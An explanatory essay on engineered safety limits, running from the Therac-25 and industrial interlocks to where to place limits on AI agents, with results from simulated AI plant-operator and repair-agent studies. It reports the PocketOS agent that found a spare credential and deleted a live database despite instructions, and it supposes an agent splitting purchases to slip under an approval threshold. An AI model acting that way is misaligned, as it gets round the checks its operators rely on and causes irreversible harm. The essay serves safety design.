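The other known fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, on January 17, 1987. The turntable had a third position for aligning the patient, with a mirror and an ordinary light in place of the treatment equipment. During setup, the software added one to a counter on every pass through a routine. Another routine checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check.

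The operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments, and the beam came on with the mirror still in place. The patient should have received 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000 over two attempts. He had terminal cancer and died in April from complications related to the overdose.

AECL's software correction simply replaced the counter with a fixed value other than zero. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doubted that correcting one fault at a time would be enough. In an internal memo, one of its directors wrote that he was not convinced the software was free of other faults that could seriously injure someone. The FDA asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable, and AECL added one, along with a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

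The Therac-25 delivers its beam in rapid pulses. The original software needed three high readings in a row before it shut off the beam, which took about 0.3 seconds. The machine in Tyler, Texas, therefore had an automatic limit, but it was too slow. A circuit added later measures each pulse and blocks the next one if the reading is too high, whatever the software does. Only administrative staff can reset the circuit.

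If the machine fires 30 pulses in 0.3 seconds and delivers 25,000 rads, each pulse delivers about 830 rads, so stopping after the first one reduces the overdose by a factor of 30. Even 830 rads is more than four times what the first Tyler patient should have received, so the turntable interlock matters too, because it keeps the beam from starting when the turntable is in the wrong position.

AECL had proposed the single-pulse circuit in June 1986 in response to the Tyler accidents, but had not yet installed it when the Yakima overdose happened. Its quality manager later said that the planned changes, which also included software changes, would have prevented that overdose. The claim came from the manufacturer, but it is plausible because a circuit that measures the beam works regardless of which programming error made the beam too strong.

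The turntable could have had an independent sensor sooner. A consultant recommended one in September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, and six months before the first accident in Tyler. Leveson and Turner conclude that manufacturers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe.

### How much testing would be enough

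AECL told users that it had tested the Therac-25 software for 2,700 hours, which turned out to mean 2,700 hours of use. A short calculation gives the most that such a record can establish. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of trials, it completes *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, testers need a run so long that a system with that failure probability would complete it at most 5% of the time:

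(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ about 3 ÷ *p*.

Ruling out a failure probability of one in 10 takes 29 trials without a failure, one in 1,000 takes about 3,000, and one in a million takes about 3 million.

The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 over two years before its first serious accident. By this rule, 500 patients without an overdose support only the claim that fewer than 0.6% of patients will receive one. Even if the 2,700 hours had been free of failures, they would have supported only the claim that failures occur less than once every 900 hours.

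Testing becomes impractical for the most demanding systems. Aviation authorities want a catastrophic failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing, or 342,000 years on one unit. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 34 years. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, described this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

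Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Under their assumptions, if a program has run for *t* hours without failing and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is only about one in two. Being even 50% confident that a program will run for a billion hours without failing therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. They also found that other evidence, such as a careful design process or experience with similar programs, could not make up the difference.

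If several teams write the program separately and the versions vote on the output, each version needs only modest reliability, provided the versions fail independently. But Butler and Finelli point out that demonstrating independence at these levels takes just as much testing. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases, and several versions failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict.

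The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. The Tyler fault appeared only when somebody edited the screen within eight seconds. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce it until the hospital's physicist told him to type faster. Slow typists would have missed it no matter how many tests they ran, but the Chicago students set it off several times a week.

AECL claimed far more than its tests supported. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification. After the Hamilton overdose, the company changed some switches and announced that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, although it had never established the overdose's cause. When a patient in Yakima developed burns later that year, the hospital's staff ruled out the machine as the cause, partly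 because of that announcement.

### Why hardware is easier to vouch for

The same arithmetic applies to a valve or a relay, but engineers have more evidence to use, because thousands of identical valves are in service and their records can be pooled. Valves fail mostly through wear, dirt or breakage, and a yearly test will find one that has jammed. A programming error is in every copy of the program from the first day, and a test that missed it last year will miss it again. Running the same program on two computers protects against a broken computer but not against the error, since both copies contain it.

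Hardware also tends to have fewer ways to fail. An engineer can test a two-position switch in both positions. The Therac-25 software ran several tasks at once that shared data, and the outcome depended on the order in which they ran. But some hardware is just as complicated. A modern chip can contain design errors, so putting a complex rule on a chip does not make the rule easier to verify. A limit's simplicity and its independence from the controller matter more than whether it is hardware or software.

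IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems, deals with this uncertainty by limiting the risk reduction that a plant can claim for an ordinary control system, one not built to the standard's requirements. The limit is a factor of 10, so the system's assumed probability of failure on demand can be no lower than 0.1, however well it has performed. Designers also may not assume that such a system makes dangerous errors less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

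Suppose a control system overfills a tank once in 11 years. The calculated rate would fall to once in about 114 years with a high-level cut-off programmed into a separate part of ordinary control equipment, and to once in about 1,300 years with a dedicated single-channel interlock that is tested yearly and has a 0.0088 probability of failing on demand. Neither figure holds if the fault that overfills the tank also disables the cut-off.

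The factor of 10 is a convention rather than a measurement, and it is probably too low for some well-made control systems. But 29 successful demands in a row would be enough to support it, while a factor of 10,000 would take about 30,000.

### What only software can do

Many useful limits depend on details that a mechanical stop cannot respond to, such as which drug is in an infusion pump or which part of the body a robot might hit. A spring or valve applies the same limit to everybody, as the dial on an insulin pen does.

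Data and money also have no physical stop. A clamp cannot block a command that deletes the live database while allowing one that deletes a test copy, because both are the same kind of electrical signal. Hardware can protect some data. No command can reach a backup on an unplugged disk, and some storage media can be written only once. But a rule such as "no more than $500 per payment" has to be a program that compares two numbers.

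A program that rejects payments over 500 can still be a good hard limit. The check takes only a few lines of code, so a reviewer can check it completely. If a bank runs it on its own servers, a fault in the customer's AI agent cannot change it. The safety checks in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had neither advantage because they were part of the same complicated software that set up the beam.

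Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, propose three layers of control for groups of drones and other robots. AI models would plan in software, and separate circuits next to the motors would limit thrust and movement. Between these layers, a programmable chip would enforce rules about timing and authorization, for example by discarding commands that arrive too late or lack a required human approval. The chip would respond within a predictable time, which ordinary software on a busy computer may not do. The design has no prototype or measurements yet, and the researchers list changing the chip's rules during a mission as an unsolved problem.

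### Five places to put a limit on an AI system

Developers can limit an AI agent at several points between the model and the thing it acts on. The table below ranks five of these points, from weakest to strongest, by how well a limit there protects against a bad decision by the model. The example is an agent that manages a company's databases.

| Where the limit is | Example | How a harmful deletion can still happen |
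|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | "Never delete live data" | The model misreads or disregards the instruction |
| A second model | Another model reviews each command | The reviewer makes the same mistake or believes a wrong explanation |
| Fixed code outside the model | A program forwards only commands on a list | The agent reaches the database by another route |
| Permissions of the target system | The agent's login can read and add data but not delete it | Somebody gives the agent a login with broader powers |
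| Hardware | Staff unplug a backup disk after each copy | No command can delete the copy, but it may be out of date |

Instructions are not a hard limit, because the model that issues the commands is also the only thing that applies the instructions. PocketOS lost its database despite written instructions against destructive commands. Instructions are still worth including, since they take almost no effort to write and may make bad commands rarer.

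A second model that checks the first model's commands is harder to classify. If its refusal blocks the command, the first model cannot override it, so the second model meets the definition of a hard limit. But nobody can state its probability of failure on demand with much confidence, and if both models come from the same family, they may miss the same errors. Its advantage is that it can block a command that would cause a harm no rule anticipated.

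Fixed code applies the same rule whatever the model writes, but it only checks commands that pass through it, so permissions in the target system are a stronger limit. A database that blocks deletions from a given login blocks them on every route that uses that login. Hardware limits come last in the chain and can work even when all the software has failed, but as the previous examples show, they are often unavailable or too crude.

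*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software for AI-driven robots that uses several of these positions at once. Before a task starts, the system checks that the model, the robot and the permissions are compatible. During the task, fixed code checks each movement against limits on position, speed and acceleration. The robot's own joint and motor limits and its emergency stop have final authority in the design, and they remain active if everything upstream fails.

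Fixed code first converts the model's output into commands for the particular robot, including any change of units, and a separate program then checks those commands. If the check came before the conversion, it would miss any error the conversion introduced. For example, a faulty conversion could turn a safe movement of 50 millimetres into one of 50 centimetres.

Checking commands gives no protection if they stop arriving, for example because a network connection fails halfway through a movement. The system therefore requires each component to send regular signals and ends the task if any of them stops. This is the software equivalent of an interlock that trips when it loses power.

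### AI operators in a simulated chemical plant

Two experiments from 2026 compared some of these positions. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a plant that makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour in a reactor and a distillation column. They gave a language model the job of plant operator. It could, for example, change the targets of the ordinary controllers, reduce production or start a spare pump, but it could not bypass or alter the plant's 11 simulated interlocks.

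The researchers ran 20 scenarios with equipment faults, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a loss of cooling. With no AI agent at all, 18 of the 20 ended with the plant stopping. They then tried four models with five kinds of check on each proposed action:

- no check beyond whether the plant could carry out the command
- a judge, which was a second call to the same model
- a simulation of the next 30 minutes, using an exact copy of the simulated plant
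- fixed rules, which required evidence from a trusted log, a named hazard, the right authority and the prescribed procedure
- the fixed rules and a simulation together

| Model | No check | Model as judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

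The numbers are plant stops out of 20. The checks made the biggest difference for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, which had 13 stops without a check, 15 with a judge and 7 with fixed rules. They made little or no difference for the other three models, and Qwen3 did slightly worse with the fixed rules. The researchers ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance.

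The small model did not cause all 13 stops that occurred when it ran unchecked, since it still did better than no agent. The fixed rules led to six fewer stops, partly by getting the model to act. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unchecked model did nothing, but with the rules it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in a structured record and getting specific feedback after a rejection may have guided it to a useful command. The experiment cannot separate that effect from the blocking of bad commands.

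Some interventions made things worse. In a different set of runs, GPT-5 nano could act again every five minutes while a fault lasted. In one run, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking, and the unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level. The controllers then drained the drum even faster, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46. The command was within the permitted range, so a cap on the setting would not have blocked it. Across the 20 scenarios in these runs, the plant stopped 9 times with no check, 11 times with the judge, 5 times with the fixed rules and 5 times with the simulation.

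A plant stop costs money, but it usually means that an interlock has worked. The experiment therefore measures how well each check maintains production and avoids triggering the interlocks. It provides little evidence of how well the check would protect people if there were no interlocks. The fixed rules are no substitute for interlocks. In a separate test, the rules blocked 12 of 20 deliberately improper proposals, including all four attempts to bypass a protective function.

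The models' response times could also change the results, because the simulation paused the plant while they worked. With the fixed rules, GPT-5 nano took an average of 28 seconds per decision and Qwen3 took 219, on the researchers' hardware. If the pump that returns liquid to the column fails and nobody acts, the plant stops after about seven minutes, and an average Qwen3 decision would take more than half of that time.

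### A repair agent with seven permitted actions

The second experiment concerns microservices, the small programs that together make up a large website or app. Restarting a failed one often solves the problem, but others may depend on it. In data from the Chinese company Alibaba, restarting one microservice affected a median of 8 others and as many as 177.

In *Rebooting Microreboot*, Bindschaedler (2026) limited a repair agent based on GPT-4 to seven actions, including restarting a service, diverting traffic from it and adding capacity. The list excluded irreversible actions, such as deleting a database table. A small trusted program checked each plan and rejected any action outside the group of services connected to the fault. It could also reverse or compensate for a plan that failed halfway. The agent could revise a rejected plan up to three times.

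Bindschaedler counted a repair as harmful if it made the service's response times or error rate more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. He compared three versions of the agent:

| What the agent could do | Harm in 100 simulated incidents | Harm in tests on a running system |
|---|---|---|
| Run any command | 77% | 27 of 30 |
| Use only the seven actions | 24% | 0 of 30 |
| Use only the seven actions, with a second agent reviewing each plan | 4% | 0 of 50 |

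The restricted list reduced simulated harm from 77% to 24%, and the reviewing agent reduced it further to 4%. The list alone left 24% because permitted actions can still cause harm. For example, restarting a service can be the wrong thing to do when dozens of others depend on it.

The tests on a running system are more convincing than the simulation, in which Bindschaedler had calibrated the estimates of harm to the agents' behaviour. However, he ran only 30 tests, so although none resulted in harm, his 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to 12%. He used two demonstration applications with moderate traffic and assumed that the agent might be mistaken but not malicious.

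The reviewer helped here, while the judge in the chemical plant did little good and may have done harm. This is possibly because the repair agent's reviewer saw only plans that had already passed the fixed checks, so it could focus on whether a permitted action suited the situation. The systems, models and measures of harm also differ too much for a direct comparison. The case for adding a second model to fixed rules is currently stronger than the case for replacing the rules with one.

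The trusted program also depends on good data, because it uses records of recent requests to identify which services are connected. When those records cover only half of the requests, the program finds just 46% of the connections. It may then classify a repair as contained even though the repair will disrupt services whose connections it missed.

Safety was also the agent's main benefit. For many services, the platform's ordinary automatic restart took about 10 seconds, while the restricted agent took about 23 because the models took 13 seconds to decide. An operator could reasonably try the ordinary restart first and use the agent only if the restart fails.

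### Standards and official guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is non-binding guidance on using AI in the computers that run equipment such as power stations and water works. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies published it in December 2025 with partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to make sure that a plant can keep running, or stop safely, if the AI fails. It also advises against letting large language models make safety decisions in such plants.

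ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is the main international document on AI in safety functions. It classifies uses of AI partly by their connection to safety. These range from AI that makes decisions inside a safety function, such as a neural network that detects whether a person is in front of a machine, to AI that is separated well enough from the safety functions that it cannot affect them.

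The report also sorts the AI technology itself into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first. The second does not fully meet them, but developers can make up the difference with additional methods. No adequate methods are known for the third. Among other arrangements, the report describes a conventional supervisor that keeps an AI component within safe limits, much like the automatic trips on the X-62A. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements for manufacturers to meet. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

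The plant operator in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation falls between the two ends of that scale, because it cannot switch off an interlock but can change how often the plant needs one. Suppose a single-channel interlock fails unnoticed once in 57 years on average and is tested every year. If the plant needs it once in ten years, an accident will get past it about once in 1,200 years. If an agent's decisions push the plant to the limit every month, the plant will nearly always need a failed interlock before its next test, and accidents will happen about once in 60 years.

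## How limits are bypassed or quietly stop working

Estimates of how often an accident gets past an interlock assume that the interlock meets the three conditions set out for the morphine pump: it limits the quantity that does the harm, covers every route to that harm, and is connected and working when a dangerous command arrives. In practice, any of these conditions can fail. The failures are hard to notice because a plant runs the same with a failed interlock as with a working one until a dangerous command arrives.

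### A fuel check in the wrong unit

On July 23, 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel at 41,000 feet, although the crew had checked the fuel before take-off. The flight needed 22,300 kg. The fuel gauges were not working, so ground staff measured the fuel with a dipstick and found 7,682 litres. To convert litres to kilograms, they multiplied by 1.77, the weight of a litre of fuel in pounds, instead of about 0.8, its weight in kilograms.

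fuel to add = (22,300 − 7,682 × 1.77) ÷ 1.77 = 4,917 litres

The correct conversion factor gives about 20,000 litres. The aircraft left with less than half the fuel it needed, and a second check at a stopover used the same wrong factor and passed. The crew had also typed 22,300 kg into the flight computer, so its running estimate of the remaining fuel was wrong too. The pilots glided to a disused air base at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone survived.

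A second calculation could not catch an error in a factor that both calculations used. The remedy is to measure the harmful quantity independently, here with a working gauge that reads in kilograms. Software can also reject any number without a unit. For the morphine pump, scanning a barcode on the drug bag would avoid relying on a nurse to type in the concentration.

A harmful total can also get past a limit if it is split into smaller actions. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for purchases above $10,000, and an AI agent has to buy equipment for $36,000. If the system rejects the order, the agent may place four orders of $9,000 simply because smaller orders go through. Most of Citigroup's mistaken share orders passed in a similar way, because each was below the limit for a single stock. The company can prevent this by applying the $10,000 threshold to the total the agent spends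 on one task, or with one supplier within 30 days.

### Guards that workers disable

Many machines that cut or press metal have interlocks that stop the machine when somebody opens the guard. Workers sometimes disable the interlocks because the stops slow them down. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues carried out two surveys for the German accident insurers to find out how common this was (*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, 2006).

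*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports a survey in which 940 people estimated the share of protective devices that workers had defeated. About 65% of them were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were other staff and managers attending training courses. The average estimate was about 37%, with 14% defeated permanently and 23% temporarily. Company safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third. Nobody counted the devices, so these figures are averages of opinions.

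The second survey looked at 202 cases in which inspectors found a defeated device or staff pointed one out. Disabling the device took 12 minutes on average, and three-quarters of the cases needed no special tool or other material. The machines were not especially old, as 58% dated from 1995 or later. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the workers how to disable the device.

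Saving time or raising output accounted for 43% of the reasons given in the first survey. Operators in the second survey also wanted a better view of the work, which guards often obstruct. Roughly 30% to 40% of the machines with devices defeated for automatic operation or for setting up offered no safe way to do the work with the device active. When workers had disabled a device for one task, they left it disabled for automatic operation in more than two-thirds of cases.

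DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a follow-up survey from 2020 to 2022 by the German accident insurers' research institute. The institute recruited the 839 respondents at trade fairs and seminars, through journals and on social media. They estimated that safeguards were defeated permanently on 10% of machines and temporarily on another 17.2%. The combined estimate for wood and metal firms was 39.6%.

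The later survey's figure of 39.6% can't be compared directly with the 37% from 2006, because the later survey counted machines and the earlier one counted devices. If every machine had four devices and workers disabled only one on each affected machine, 39.6% of machines would mean about 10% of devices. About 57% of respondents thought disabling devices had become less common over the previous decade, and 18.5% thought it had become more common. It has probably declined, but the surveys are too different to show by how much.

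In the later survey, 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. Respondents whose managers tolerated the practice estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and were about twice as likely to report an accident caused by it (36.8% against 17.9%). Some of that difference may arise because people who have investigated an accident know more about what managers tolerated.

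Nobody has a reliable count of injuries from disabled guards. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a French bulletin on occupational risks, gives a figure of about 10,000 a year. Insurers' statistics at the time of the 2006 study did not record whether a guard had been disabled, and DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) infers "several thousand" accidents a year from experts' estimates. The same leaflet describes a fatal accident at a glass-grinding machine whose light barrier had been removed. A court sentenced the company's management to prison and a fine for tolerating the removal.

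### What ISO 14119 requires

ISO 14119 is the international standard for interlocks on machine guards. ISO (2024) defines defeat as a foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that makes an interlock inoperative or bypasses it. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a clause on designing machines to minimize the motivation for this. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from an interlock manufacturer, explains the procedure in the previous edition:

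1. The designer applies the standard's basic requirements for interlocks.
2. The designer then considers whether anyone would have a reason to defeat the interlock. If not, nothing more is necessary.
3. If there is a reason, the designer tries to remove or reduce it by changing the machine or adding special modes for tasks such as setting up, changing tools and finding faults.
4. If a reason remains, the designer has to make the interlock harder to defeat.

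Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster from another manufacturer, has a table for the second step. For each task, the designer notes whether a worker can do it without defeating the interlock, then rates how much working without the guard would improve speed, visibility, comfort and other aspects of the task. The fourth step includes concealed mounting, permanent fastening and interlocks that respond only to a coded counterpart on the guard.

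A rough calculation shows why the third step is more useful than the fourth. Suppose a machine jams 20 times a shift, and the guard adds 30 seconds to each repair, or ten minutes a shift. A worker who spends 12 minutes disabling the guard recovers that time during the second shift. If better fastening raised the 12 minutes to an hour, the worker would still recover it by the end of the sixth. But suppose the machine had a mode for clearing jams with the guard open, in which it moved slowly and only while the worker held down a switch. If that mode saved the ten minutes, the worker would have little reason to disable the guard.

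Fortress Safety complained that a draft of the new edition still emphasized the fourth step over the reasons people defeat interlocks. ISO (2007) had already noted in an amendment that alternative operating modes can remove the temptation to defeat them.

The standard is voluntary. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the British edition, includes a June 2026 amendment that links its clauses to the safety requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive. Once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the corresponding requirements. That helps with new machines. When workers have disabled a safeguard on a machine already in use, DGUV advises the company to restore it immediately, find out why they disabled it, without blaming anyone, and then fix the cause, for example by adding a set-up mode.

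The same approach suits AI agents, which may also try to get around a limit that stops their work. At PocketOS, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, searched for another credential, and found one that could delete the live database. Including instructions for requesting approval in a refusal makes such a search less likely, but the other credential still has to be out of the agent's reach.

### Overrides that outlast the maintenance

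Staff sometimes have a good reason to switch off a safeguard, such as testing it or protecting someone working nearby. The danger is that the override lasts longer or covers more than the reason requires.

The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea had fire pumps that could start automatically. They drew in seawater with enough force to endanger divers, so the crew switched them to manual control during diving work. An earlier audit had recommended doing this only when divers were close to the intakes, but the crew kept doing it wherever divers were working. On July 6, 1988, the pumps were on manual when an explosion set the platform on fire, and nobody could reach them to start them. The disaster killed 167 people. Without the override, the pumps might have started automatically and helped fight the fire, though the explosion may have damaged them or their pipes too badly.

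Overrides also raise an interlock's probability of failure on demand. For the single-channel interlock on the solvent tank, tested yearly, that probability was 0.0088 without overrides. If staff override it for eight hours twice a year, they add 16 hours out of 8,760, or about 0.002. If they forget an override and leave it in place for one month each year, they add 0.083, more than nine times the original probability.

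Like an exception to a dose or trading limit, an override should expire automatically, and someone other than the person doing the repair should approve any renewal. The control room should also display every active override. Hospital pumps need a similar rule for infusions that staff run outside the drug library.

### The missing padlock at Buncefield

On the evening of December 10, 2005, a pipeline began filling a tank with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. Shortly after 3 a.m. the tank's level gauge stuck. The high-level alarms used the same gauge, so they could not sound. The last safeguard, an independent switch near the top of the tank, should have cut off the flow.

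The switch did not respond. From about 5:37 a.m. petrol poured out of the top of the tank, and more than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded at 6:01. The explosion injured 43 people and started a fire that burned for days. Nobody died, probably because it was early on a Sunday and the surrounding offices were almost empty.

Investigators found that the switch had a test lever, which a padlock had to hold in its working position. The supplier had not made this clear to the company that installed the switch or to the depot. Nobody fitted the padlock, and after a test the lever did not stay in that position. The depot had a separate sensor, as good practice recommends, and had tested it, but the test left the switch unable to work.

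The formula for an interlock's probability of failure on demand assumes that every test leaves the equipment in working order. If a test leaves it disabled with probability *m*, and the fault lasts until the next test, then approximately

probability of failure on demand = *m* + *λT* ÷ 2.

Suppose one test in 50 leaves the solvent tank's interlock disabled. With yearly tests, the probability that the interlock won't work when needed rises from 0.0088 to 0.029. Monthly tests lower it only to 0.021, because they shorten the time a fault can go undetected but don't make each test less likely to leave the interlock disabled. A better remedy is a lever that springs back by itself, or a second person who confirms after the test that the switch is in its working position.

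The depot's gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August. Staff had repeatedly freed it, but nobody had established why it stuck. A program that compared the gauge reading with the flow through the pipeline could have raised an alarm within minutes of the gauge sticking that night. The reading stayed the same while petrol entered the tank at about 550 cubic metres an hour, adding roughly 1,400 cubic metres before the tank overflowed.

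### A loose cartridge in an insulin pump

Mechanical limits can also depend on a small part that people don't think of as a safeguard. In Medtronic's MiniMed 600 series insulin pumps, a motor pushes a piston into an insulin cartridge, and the software limits the dose by controlling how far the piston moves. This limit depends on a plastic retainer ring that holds the cartridge in place.

If the ring that holds an insulin pump's cartridge in place breaks, the cartridge can come loose. A user who pushes it back in while the tube is still connected to the body may inject insulin that the software never released. Insulin usually contains 100 units per millilitre, so a tenth of a millilitre is 10 units, more than some people take with a meal. The pump's maximum dose setting can't prevent this because the force comes from the user's hand. The only remaining limit is the amount of insulin in the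 cartridge, which can be as much as 300 units.

Medtronic began a recall in November 2019. In February 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration put the recall, which then covered about 322,000 pumps in the United States, in its most serious class. Medtronic had received more than 26,000 complaints, and the agency knew of 2,175 injuries and one death. Those reports do not establish that the ring caused each injury, particularly because people with diabetes can have dangerous blood sugar levels for many other reasons.

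At first, users had to inspect the ring and stop using the pump if it was damaged or missing. In October 2021 Medtronic said it would replace every pump that had the original type of ring, damaged or not. This is a stronger remedy because it doesn't rely on hundreds of thousands of people noticing a crack. Disconnecting the tube from the body before handling the cartridge also helps, because nothing can then flow from the pump into the body even if the ring has failed.

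### An attack on safety controllers

In 2017 attackers put malicious code on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Staff had left a key switch in the position that allowed reprogramming. The controllers shut the plant down, apparently because of an error in the attackers' code, and nobody was hurt.

Random failure rates don't account for an attacker, who can disable a safeguard and then cause the condition it should have stopped. Two identical controllers offer little extra protection if the same person can reprogram both. Programmable safeguards therefore need a physical barrier to changes, such as a key switch whose key staff remove and lock away after authorized work. An alarm can alert staff when the switch is in the wrong position. A spring-loaded relief valve makes a useful second safeguard because nobody can change its setting over a network.

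### Whether limits make people careless

Some critics of safety devices argue that people take more risks once they feel protected. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths because drivers drove more dangerously in response. On his account, the rules protected people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

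Later evidence is mixed. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared American states over time and found that greater seat belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, with no significant increase among people outside them. But in a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, Aschenbrenner and Biehl found that drivers with anti-lock brakes, which help a driver keep control during hard braking, drove more aggressively than drivers without them and had about as many accidents.

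One plausible explanation is that drivers notice improved brakes every day and take advantage of them, while a seat belt changes nothing until a crash. A hard limit set well above normal use is more like the seat belt because people rarely encounter it, though they may still hear about it. Leveson and Turner report that a Therac-25 operator had learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. The operator was also used to frequent error messages, so trust in the machine was only part of the problem.

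The German survey of disabled guards suggests that people do not adjust fully to their level of protection. Operators rated the danger from the missing safeguard at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. More than 80% of the operators did not feel unsafe. They had apparently become used to working without the guard instead of becoming more wary to compensate for its absence.

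The stronger a limit is, the more careless people would have to become to cancel its benefit. Suppose small errors, which stay below the limit, cause 20 units of harm a year and large errors cause 80. If a hard limit stops 99% of the large errors, total harm falls from 100 to 20.8, and people would have to make 4.8 times as many errors to bring it back to 100. But if the limit is only a warning that stops one large error in five, total harm falls to 84, and a 19% increase in errors would cancel the benefit.

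Small errors are still a concern because a hard limit doesn't stop them and carelessness makes them more common. Operators can watch for this by counting how often a limit blocks an action. If the count rises, either the controller is making more mistakes or the limit no longer fits the work. Either problem needs attention before the limit fails.

### Auditing one action

An audit should start with the harm and trace every route to it, because a list of safeguards would leave out the routes that have none.

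Suppose a small waterworks treats 100 cubic metres of water an hour, and a program controls the pump that adds chlorine. The target is 1 mg per litre. Staff want the concentration always to stay below 4 mg per litre, the US limit for the yearly average. They dilute the chlorine solution from 120 to 40 grams per litre. The pump normally adds 2.5 litres of the diluted solution an hour and can add at most 7.5. The treated water flows into a tank that holds 500 cubic metres.

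The audit found five ways an overdose could happen. In every row except the first, the chlorine level shown is the level the water could reach if the limit failed.

| Route | Chlorine level (mg per litre) | Limit | Last test | Who can change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program runs the pump at full speed | 3 | Size of the pump | At installation | Whoever buys the next pump |
| The water flow falls to 20 cubic metres an hour with the pump at full speed | 15 | A switch cuts the pump's power when the flow is below 80 | 14 months ago | Any technician with the override key |
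| Staff forget to dilute the solution, and the pump runs at full speed | 9 | A chlorine meter sounds an alarm | Last week | The program |
| The full 200-litre solution tank siphons into the water within an hour | 80 | Anti-siphon valve | No record | Any technician |
| Staff pour 20 litres of undiluted solution into the water tank by hand | 5.8 | Written instructions | Not testable | Shift supervisor |

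As long as the solution and the water flow are right, the pump's size effectively limits the harm from a faulty program, which may have been the plant's main worry. The siphon could do far more damage, and nobody knows whether its valve works, so the plant should test that valve first. The flow switch is overdue for its yearly test, and its override needs an expiry time.

The chlorine meter measures the harmful quantity directly but only sounds an alarm, and the program can change the alarm's threshold. The plant could connect the meter to a separate relay that cuts the pump's power at 3.5 mg per litre, a threshold the program cannot change. This would protect against the undiluted solution and back up the flow switch. It would not stop a siphon, which needs no power, or an operator adding solution from a container. To limit how much an operator could add from one container, the plant could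 stock undiluted solution in 5-litre containers, each of which would raise the chlorine level in the tank by only 1.2 mg per litre.

The new interlock also has to act in time. If water takes five minutes to reach the meter, about 8 cubic metres pass before the pump stops. At 9 mg per litre, that water would raise the average level in the tank by about 0.13 mg per litre once mixed, which is harmless. The interlock should also close the inlet, because untreated water would follow if only the pump stopped. Staff would then have about five hours to find the fault before the tank ran out.

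The plant should repeat the audit whenever it changes the equipment. If it replaces the pump with one twice as large, the program could raise the chlorine level to 6 mg per litre by itself, even though nobody has changed a safety setting.
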